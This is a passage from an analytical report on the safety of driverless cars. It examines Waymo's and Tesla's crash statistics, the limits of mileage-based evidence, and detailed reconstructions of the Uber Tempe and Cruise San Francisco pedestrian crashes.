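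The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as well as old cars without automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly test the effect of older cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive. There is also little evidence comparing Waymo with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made an early comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco, when Waymo had only about a million driverless miles.

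### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The "rule of three" gives a rough estimate of the miles needed. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So after N miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N.

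IIHS found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. The Waymo record was therefore compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one. Cars that had fatal crashes at the human rate would have had about a one in three chance of the same record.

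| Claim about fatal crashes | Rate to rule out, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than human drivers | 2.2 | 136 million | 8 months |
| Less than half as many | 1.1 | 272 million | 16 months |
| At least 80% fewer | 0.44 | 680 million | 3.3 years |

One fatal crash, whoever caused it, raises the requirement in the first row to about 215 million miles. The requirement also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. That rate counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and using it would raise the first row to 224 million miles.

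Waymo has now driven more than 271 million miles. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal, not counting those still marked unknown. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have one fatal crash or none less than 2% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The evidence on deaths is encouraging but much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

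### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside a Santa Monica elementary school turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. This account comes from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, as reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. In its opening summary, NHTSA reported that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV.

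Education Week (2026) quotes a Waymo statement that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo also said its model estimated that a human driver in the same situation would have hit her at 14 mph.

Braking a fraction of a second earlier accounts for the difference. At 17 mph a car covers 25 feet a second, and hard braking can slow it to 6 mph in about 10 feet. A driver who braked half a second later would have covered those 10 feet at full speed. Once the child was in the road, knowing what a child is or why children run towards schools would not have helped any driver.

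It might have helped earlier. BGR argues that a human driver would know to expect erratic children near a school and would slow down in advance. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, here 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The margin is thin because Waymo's speeds are approximate, but slowing slightly in advance would have helped as much as the fast reaction did. Waymo's comparison does not settle whether a human would have slowed down, because it starts the human driver in the same situation, after the approach.

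The speed limit was 15 mph in the school zone, which ended about 40 feet before the impact, and 25 mph beyond it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That doesn't follow, because a car accelerating gently after a turn can go from 15 to 17 mph in about 14 feet. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that many human drivers ignore the limit in school zones and that a faster car would have hurt the child far more.

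NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place, and the NTSB's preliminary findings do not determine a probable cause. If investigators conclude that the car should have slowed down, fixing the problem would not require general intelligence, because school drop-off happens every weekday at a known place and engineers can write a rule for it.

### Rare situations inside an average

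Waymo argues on its safety page that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations that people handle. Its examples are a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light, which it says happen regularly at its scale. The argument works for such regular hazards, but crash rates reveal little about the long tail, because failures there are too few to change the average much. If rare situations had caused five more injury crashes in 271 million miles, Waymo's reduction would still round to 82%.

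The fleet has also driven too few miles to show how well the cars handle any one kind of rare event. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles has come up about three times. Even if the cars handled it correctly every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, according to the exact form of the rule of three for small numbers. Koopman complains, Infobae reports, that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents.

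Waymo's published comparison leaves out some failures. The three taxis that drove into the closure on US 101 in November 2026 hit nothing, and they were on a freeway, which the comparison excludes. A more serious incident happened on the same highway a year earlier. According to Understanding AI, on a rainy day in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways up a ramp just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. Just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

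Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records count human-driven vehicles on the same basis. In that account nothing touched the Waymo, so the figures would exclude the crash even if they covered freeways. A person who had taken the ramp by mistake would have driven on to the next exit.

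## Tesla's attempt to drive anywhere with cameras and one network

Tesla is trying to make cars that drive themselves using cameras alone, without the detailed maps, lidar and radar that Waymo's cars rely on. Its system is end-to-end, meaning one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and speed. Musk has called this "a general solution that works anywhere", according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

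Tesla leaves out lidar, which Musk considered too expensive and unnecessary, according to Boshouwers in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. Without lidar, the software has to estimate distances from pictures, and low sun, fog or snow can blind a camera.

### How one network learns to drive

Tesla sells a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports 1.74 million active subscriptions. Customers' cars supply the training data.

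Training of this kind usually starts with imitation. Developers collect camera video of people driving, along with the path each driver took. The network receives the video and outputs a path, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring that output closer to the driver's path. After many millions of adjustments, the network's paths are usually close to what a person would do, though no engineer has written a rule for junctions or cyclists.

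Small errors compound when a network learns by imitation. The recordings mostly show competent driving, so few of them contain the view from a car that has drifted half a metre to one side, and the network's next choice there is likely to be worse. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error each time. In a ten-minute drive it would make 0.06 errors on average. If the first error instead made every later decision wrong, the average would be about 180, because the total would grow with the square of the drive's length.

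Developers therefore refine the network in closed-loop simulation, where other cars react to the simulated car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that replaying a recording isn't enough, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. In closed-loop simulation, the network can try many ways through the same scene, and the algorithm strengthens the choices that score well, for example by making progress without a collision. This method, reinforcement learning, gives the network practice in recovering from its own mistakes, but only in scenes that the simulator produces. The scoring also has to capture what good driving is in each scene.

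### Why one network might cope with surprises

Older driving systems use separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and a planner that works from their outputs. In Koopman's example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole, if the modules pass on only "person" and "stop sign", the planner has no information about the hand. A single network works from the whole image. If enough recordings show drivers waiting for road workers who hold signs, training can make the network respond to the hand, the jacket or the cones, even if no engineer thought of them.

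The network also uses the same weights for every kind of scene, so training on one kind may help with another. A network that has learned to give a wobbling cyclist more room might do the same for a horse. This is the main reason to expect an end-to-end system to generalise where separate modules would not.

In January 2026 Musk said that safe driving without supervision needs about 10 billion miles of training data because some situations are extremely rare, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). Customers had driven 8 billion miles with FSD by February and were adding a billion in less than two months. At that pace they would have passed 10 billion by the summer.

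Ten billion miles of driving would include about 100 examples of an event that happens once in 100 million miles, and each time a person in the car might show the network what to do. But in the harder of Koopman's two hypothetical cases, the same mileage would reveal fewer than a tenth of the kinds of surprise, so the network would have to generalise to handle the rest.

The counter-argument is that failures in the long tail may be independent. A car may misread a funeral procession and a flooded underpass for unrelated reasons, and fixing the first failure would then leave the second as likely as before. If a network fails in a thousand equally common kinds of situation, and each failure has its own cause, a hundred repairs would remove a tenth of the failures. A single repair would remove as many if a hundred of the failures came from one weakness, such as poor judgement of depth.

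Using the same network weights in every scene can also cause problems, because retraining that corrects one behaviour can make another worse. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* describes Tesla's updates as often two steps forward and one step back. That is a journalist's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with this problem.

Leaving every horse out of the training data and then seeing how the network drives past one would test whether it can handle something it was never trained on. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval of supervised driving, reports more limited tests. In more than 230,000 tests across six European cities, there were no safety-critical events and the pass rate was above 99%. That is some evidence that the network can drive in unfamiliar cities. But each test involved a predefined road element, such as a traffic light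 or a roundabout, so the tests provide little evidence about situations that nobody listed. By the rule of three, the result is also compatible with one safety-critical event in every 77,000 encounters with these elements.

### The taxi service

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small group of invited riders and an employee in each car. Within weeks, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of its taxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

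The company began removing the employees on 22 January 2026. It started driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). Driverless rides in San Antonio began on 9 November. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Many of the new ones are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September.

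NHTSA opened an inquiry that same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry concerns certification more than driving. The agency wants to know how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls meets federal safety standards, and whether the company decided that some standards did not apply.

A petition that NHTSA took up in October is more relevant to how the cars drive. It alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes. If the allegation is true, the cars are failing in one of the most predictable situations on the road. The network may have learned to speed there by imitating human drivers, many of whom ignore these limits. Waymo's engineers can store a school zone and its hours in the map, but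 Tesla's would have to penalise speeding in training or add a separate rule on top of the network.

### Crashes and miles

According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, federal records held 43 crash reports for the robotaxi service through September 2026. Of these, 19 involved a car with an employee on board, and the other 24 involved a car without one. The table compares these counts with the mileage where it is known. The mileage with employees on board is an estimate that Fortune (2026) used, and the driverless mileage comes from Tesla.

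| Period | Employee in the car | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | about 800,000 | 57,000 |
| 22 January to July 2026 | No | 9 | about 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August and September 2026 | No | 15 | about 1.6 million | 107,000 |

Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles. But by Tesla's mileage, the driverless taxis went more than twice as far between crashes in August and September as they had before. The mileage in the middle row leaves out about the last week of July, which slightly exaggerates the difference, and nine crashes are too few to establish a trend.

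Fortune compares the 57,000 miles with Tesla's own estimate that a human driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the taxis' crash rate about four times as high. The comparison is too harsh on the taxis because the federal reports include trivial contacts and crashes that other people caused. EVWire (2026) notes that human drivers were at fault in many of the incidents up to March, for instance by running into the back of a stopped Tesla. But the comparison is too kind to the taxis in another respect, because the employees in the cars presumably prevented some crashes.

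The median speed just before impact in the Cybercab crashes was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relays Electrek's count. In one crash a Cybercab drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park, and in another a Cybercab went over a raised concrete edge, a pavement and a kerb. Lidar can measure a raised edge directly, whereas cameras have to infer it. The pothole is harder for any sensor to detect because the water hides its depth, but most drivers know that a wide puddle in a car park may cover a hole, so they steer round it.

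Five of the 43 crashes happened while staff were driving the car remotely, which goes further than the remote assistance described earlier. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* describes a car that got stuck on a dead-end street in Houston and sent a request for help. The remote driver took over, and the car ended up on a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. In another case, a remote driver hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Motorhead found no crashes under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

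### How far anyone can check Tesla's safety claims

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told investors that the company's driverless taxis had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". He said the reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Even by his definition of "notable", the distance was too short to show much about the taxis' safety. Live in the Future (2026) calculated that a human driver would have had about a 35% chance of the same record.

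By 18 October Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.1 million miles without a driver, and Tesla claimed in a new safety report that they had injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) found that Tesla's method counts injuries only from collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. The count excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and a person went to hospital.

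Waymo counts such crashes against itself, and Tesla's human benchmark probably includes them too. That benchmark is 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, between IIHS's 1.49 and Waymo's 3.77, both of which include them. Counted the same way, federal records through September show one driverless injury crash in nearly 2 million miles, compared with about six expected at Tesla's benchmark rate. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have one crash or none about 2% of the time. At the IIHS rate, the expected number is three and the chance is about 20%. The record is encouraging, but it covers mostly slow streets and depends heavily on which benchmark is fair for them.

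Outsiders can check only part of this, because only Tesla knows the mileage. Until May 2026, Tesla redacted every crash narrative it sent to NHTSA, a practice Electrek had long complained about, but anyone can now read the narratives for the robotaxis.

Tesla's claims about customers' cars are much harder to check. The narratives of Level 2 crashes are still secret, including those of four crashes that Cybercabs had in September with test drivers on board, one of them at 53 mph. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found those fatal crashes in the same redacted records. Tesla concedes that the assumptions behind its comparison with the average American driver may bias the result in either direction. Its finance chief nevertheless reportedly called FSD "10x safer" than a human driver, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office.

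### Waymo's objections

In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, published the ten lessons quoted above. He told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at its operating scale. One reason, according to his post, is that engineers can't easily see how such a network reaches its decisions.

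The companies differ less than this suggests, because Waymo has also replaced many small modules with a few large networks. It adds a separate layer of software that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks the path if it breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer does a similar job to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's formal rules and has the same weakness, since it depends on the car reading the road correctly. The layer did not prevent a freeway ban three months later, when California called Waymo's cars there an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

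Waymo's other main objection is that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". When a customer takes over early, no one learns whether the car would have coped, and people deal with odd situations without noticing that they have done so. A supervising driver, for example, would have turned round in the dead end where the Tesla got stuck. But the objection weakens as Tesla adds driverless miles of its own, which are the experience that Waymo calls irreplaceable. Waymo itself tested with people at the wheel for years before it removed them.

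Waymo also has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends. Axios notes that they favour a company with a long head start and years of driving data. Waymo gave no figures for how far the end-to-end systems fell short, so outsiders can't judge whether better training would have closed the gap.

Tesla and two other companies that build end-to-end systems, Wayve in London and Waabi in Toronto, say their networks can reason much as humans do. If so, fixed rules might sometimes get in the way. Rules that strictly enforced traffic law would have kept Brooks from driving the wrong way out of his blocked street. The companies also argue that their approach makes commercial sense because a network that needs no detailed map can enter a new city quickly. Tesla's supporters add that the company is close to generalising and would then overtake Waymo, but Electrek sees no clear evidence of that.

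Tesla doesn't always claim that FSD can handle unfamiliar situations. In December 2025 its AI account wrote that FSD "is trained on billions of real-world miles, including power outages", which is a claim that the system has seen such situations before. More examples make a car safer, but under Chollet's definitions the ability it gains from them is local generalisation, however many there are.

### Whether Tesla relies on a restricted domain too

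Tesla's driverless taxis work in parts of seven cities in two states with mild winters. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that they stay mostly at low speed and off freeways. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the service closed at 10 p.m. in early September, and that Elluswamy said all-night rides depended on a coming version of the software. Only 113,000 of the 3.1 million driverless miles were driven in rain. Engadget cites a Reuters reporter in Dallas who needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip that normally takes 20 minutes by freeway.

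Tesla has given more than one explanation for the limits. In July its head of vehicle engineering said the company expanded city by city because regulations differ, while its finance chief mentioned "kinks" in software and operations. In October Elluswamy said the main obstacles were still technological and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Customers' own Teslas will not drive unsupervised until about then, and then only inside the robotaxi areas.

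Tesla's supervised product runs on almost any American road, which no Waymo does. The network is general in that sense, but Tesla trusts it to drive without a person supervising only where the driving is easier. Krafcik's forecast that driverless cars would always have limits therefore fits Tesla's taxis as well as Waymo's.

The two kinds of limit may still differ in how quickly they can be lifted. If the network generalises, its crash rate in a new city should match its rate in Austin from the first week. Tesla publishes its driverless miles by city, and the federal reports give the location of each crash, so anyone could compare the rates. The comparison would not yet be conclusive, because by mid-October the cars had driven 2.1 million miles in Austin but only 160,000 in the three Florida cities combined, where the Austin crash rate would produce about two crashes.

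## Two crashes unlike human ones: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

An Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 each seriously harmed a pedestrian through a non-human failure, a mistake that an attentive person would almost never make. Software doesn't drink, tire or look at a phone, but it can lose track of a person in plain view of its sensors. Investigators reconstructed both crashes to fractions of a second, so it is unusually clear when each car went wrong.

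### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The car was driving itself along a route Uber had mapped in advance, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

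| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
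| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them it had no speed or direction, so it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that she was travelling along the road, although she was walking across it the whole time and the sensors had recorded this.

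According to the NTSB's technical description, the software did not assume a goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still use their movement to predict a crossing if it kept detecting them as pedestrians. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. In its narrative, the NTSB wrote less exactly that the design did not consider jaywalkers.

A separate design choice then used up most of the remaining time. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not warn the operator during the pause. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely make it less severe. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds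 before the car hit her at 39 mph. The car had already slowed from about 44 mph, initially because of a right turn ahead on its route.

Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 163 feet from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 137 feet, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had 73 feet left. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had acted instantly. Because real brakes take a moment to act, the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed.

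The operator, like the software, could probably have prevented the death, but she was looking down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same SUV slowly could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The crash therefore involved both an ordinary human failure and a non-human one.

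Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers, so calling the crash an edge case would be too generous to the company. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for jaywalkers. Repeatedly testing the software with a dummy pushing a bicycle might well have exposed the changing labels.

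Uber made several repairs before it returned to public roads in December 2018:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- The car braked hard as soon as it detected an emergency, even if braking could only soften the impact.
- Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber's cars had previously switched it off in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other.
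- Two employees rode in each car, and a camera checked that the one in the driver's seat was watching the road.

Uber then simulated the crash with its newer software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation showed that the repair worked for a case the engineers already knew, but not how the software would handle a person pushing a wheelchair or carrying a ladder. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It agreed to sell the division to Aurora in December 2020, so Uber never tested the repair in a large driverless service.

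### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a woman crossed 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which was pulling away from the traffic light, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The human driver of a Nissan in that lane hit her, which threw her in front of the robotaxi, and then fled.

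The technical account comes from the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis with a law firm's review of the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two reports. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk |
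| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, at 19.1 mph, sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
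| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheels' rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her is in dispute. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point, so a car that began braking when the Nissan hit her would have stopped well short of her.

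Exponent estimated that drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver at the fast end of that range would have had just enough time to stop, but most would not. Koopman thinks the car should have slowed earlier. Its speed more than doubled while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software also tracked her and the Nissan on a collision course, but it did not account for a possible impact between them.

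Dragging her was the failure unlike a human driver's, and even Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Just before the car hit her, the lidar used to locate the impact had a view of only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but because the software had recorded a side collision, it tried to pull over to the edge of the road.

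The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but the stored map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the drag, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. It eventually stopped the car because her body had made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Otherwise, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

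Remote assistance did not help. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them recalled, "You could see and hear the bumps." If the car had paused for a few seconds, they could have told it to stay where it was.

Some caution about the evidence is reasonable, because Exponent is known for working with defendants and its analysis is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024). But the facts most damaging to Cruise are in reports the company paid for, so they are unlikely to be exaggerated.

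Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 so that cars would remain stopped after crashes like this one. California's DMV had suspended the company's permits on 24 October, accusing Cruise of not disclosing the drag at their first meeting. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, cites a news report that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million. Cruise did not resume driverless rides before General Motors closed it, so nobody knows whether the fix would have worked in a different crash.

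### Missing ideas or ordinary faults

In each crash, the software lacked an idea that any competent person has. Uber's software did not treat an object as the same object, with the same past, after reclassifying it. Cruise's did not account for the possibility that a person the car had just hit, and who was no longer in view, might be underneath it.

Uber's problem was the labels, while Cruise's was the pedestrian's position. Exponent found that losing her position contributed to the drag but losing the label "pedestrian" did not, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Koopman describes the car as behaving as if it had forgotten her, although it had recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away. A human driver could have reasoned that she had been there a moment ago and must still be close.

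Engineers did not need to give either system an understanding of the scene to fix the fault behind its crash, though sceptics can fairly say that both crashes show what happens when a system has only categories and rules. Within months, Uber's engineers enabled their software to track objects it could not identify, as air-defence radar has long done with aircraft. For Cruise, a simple rule would have been enough: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until a remote worker has looked. A sensor underneath the car or a test with a dummy under the wheels would also have been a safeguard, and the correct lane edge in the map might have kept the car where it was.

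A rule of this kind has a drawback. Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for stalling and blocking streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the decision to pull over without waiting. Moving aside is usually right after a light scrape with another vehicle and usually wrong after hitting a person, unless the car is on a railway crossing. People can judge such cases without a rule for each. The car's makers can leave the exceptions to remote staff, so that people outside the car supply the common sense, provided that the car waits for them.

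The sceptics' better argument is that both repairs were easy to design after the crash, but nobody had made them before it. According to the law firm's report, Cruise staff considered it impractical to track a pedestrian in such a crash, and used phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers should not let their own sense of what is reasonable replace methodical safety work. A methodical team only needs to ask what the car will do if it hits someone and then loses track of them, which it can do without foreseeing that another car will throw a pedestrian into its path.

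### A towed pickup and a utility pole

One of Waymo's 2024 recalls followed two milder failures of the same kind. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was improperly towing a pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle to the road. A Waymo hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. The company said that the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led its software to predict the wrong path, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. A person would see that the pickup had to follow the tow truck, whichever way the pickup faced.

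Waymo began releasing a software update on 20 December, nine days after it reported the collisions to the police (Waymo, 2024). The recall formally covered 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*. Waymo's later recalls, over school buses, floods and freeway work zones, were for other kinds of failure, which is consistent with the towing repair still working while new kinds of unexpected situations continue to arise.

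In May 2024, an empty Waymo that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at low speed, and the company recalled the software in 672 vehicles. According to the recall report, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of the harm a collision would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. Waymo corrected both. The car had detected the pole, but its software did not treat it as something the car must not hit, as any driver would. Years earlier, an Uber test car had hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane.

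### Less harm overall, from stranger mistakes

A driverless fleet can make mistakes that look absurd to people and still cause less harm than human drivers. If human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance, a fleet might prevent 90 of those injuries but cause five that no human driver would have caused. It would then injure 15 people, 85 fewer than human drivers, though a third of its injuries would look absurd. Waymo's crash record roughly follows this pattern. People also forgive familiar mistakes more easily. The operator in Tempe was doing something that many drivers do, and the Nissan's driver in San Francisco hit a person without braking and then left.

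Failures unlike human ones still matter, partly because every car in a fleet shares them. If one human driver misjudges a badly towed pickup, the next will probably get it right. Two Waymos misjudged one in the same way within minutes because they ran the same software. All of Uber's test cars of the same model ran the same software as the car that killed Herzberg. An update can fix the whole fleet in weeks, but until then every car has the flaw.

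These failures can also concentrate harm on particular people. Uber's flaw was most dangerous to people who did not fit one of the software's labels, such as someone pushing a bicycle or a loaded cart. A fleet could have an excellent average safety record and still be unusually dangerous to them.

Finally, they are hard to anticipate, both for engineers and for other people on the road, who expect a driver to stop after hitting someone. A good safety record gives little warning of them. The San Francisco crash caused the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. By the rule of three, five million miles without such an injury is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive nevertheless called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record.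 Cruise kept its other cars on the road with the same collision software until the DMV suspended its permits three weeks after the crash.

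## Three software recalls: school buses, floods and freeway work zones

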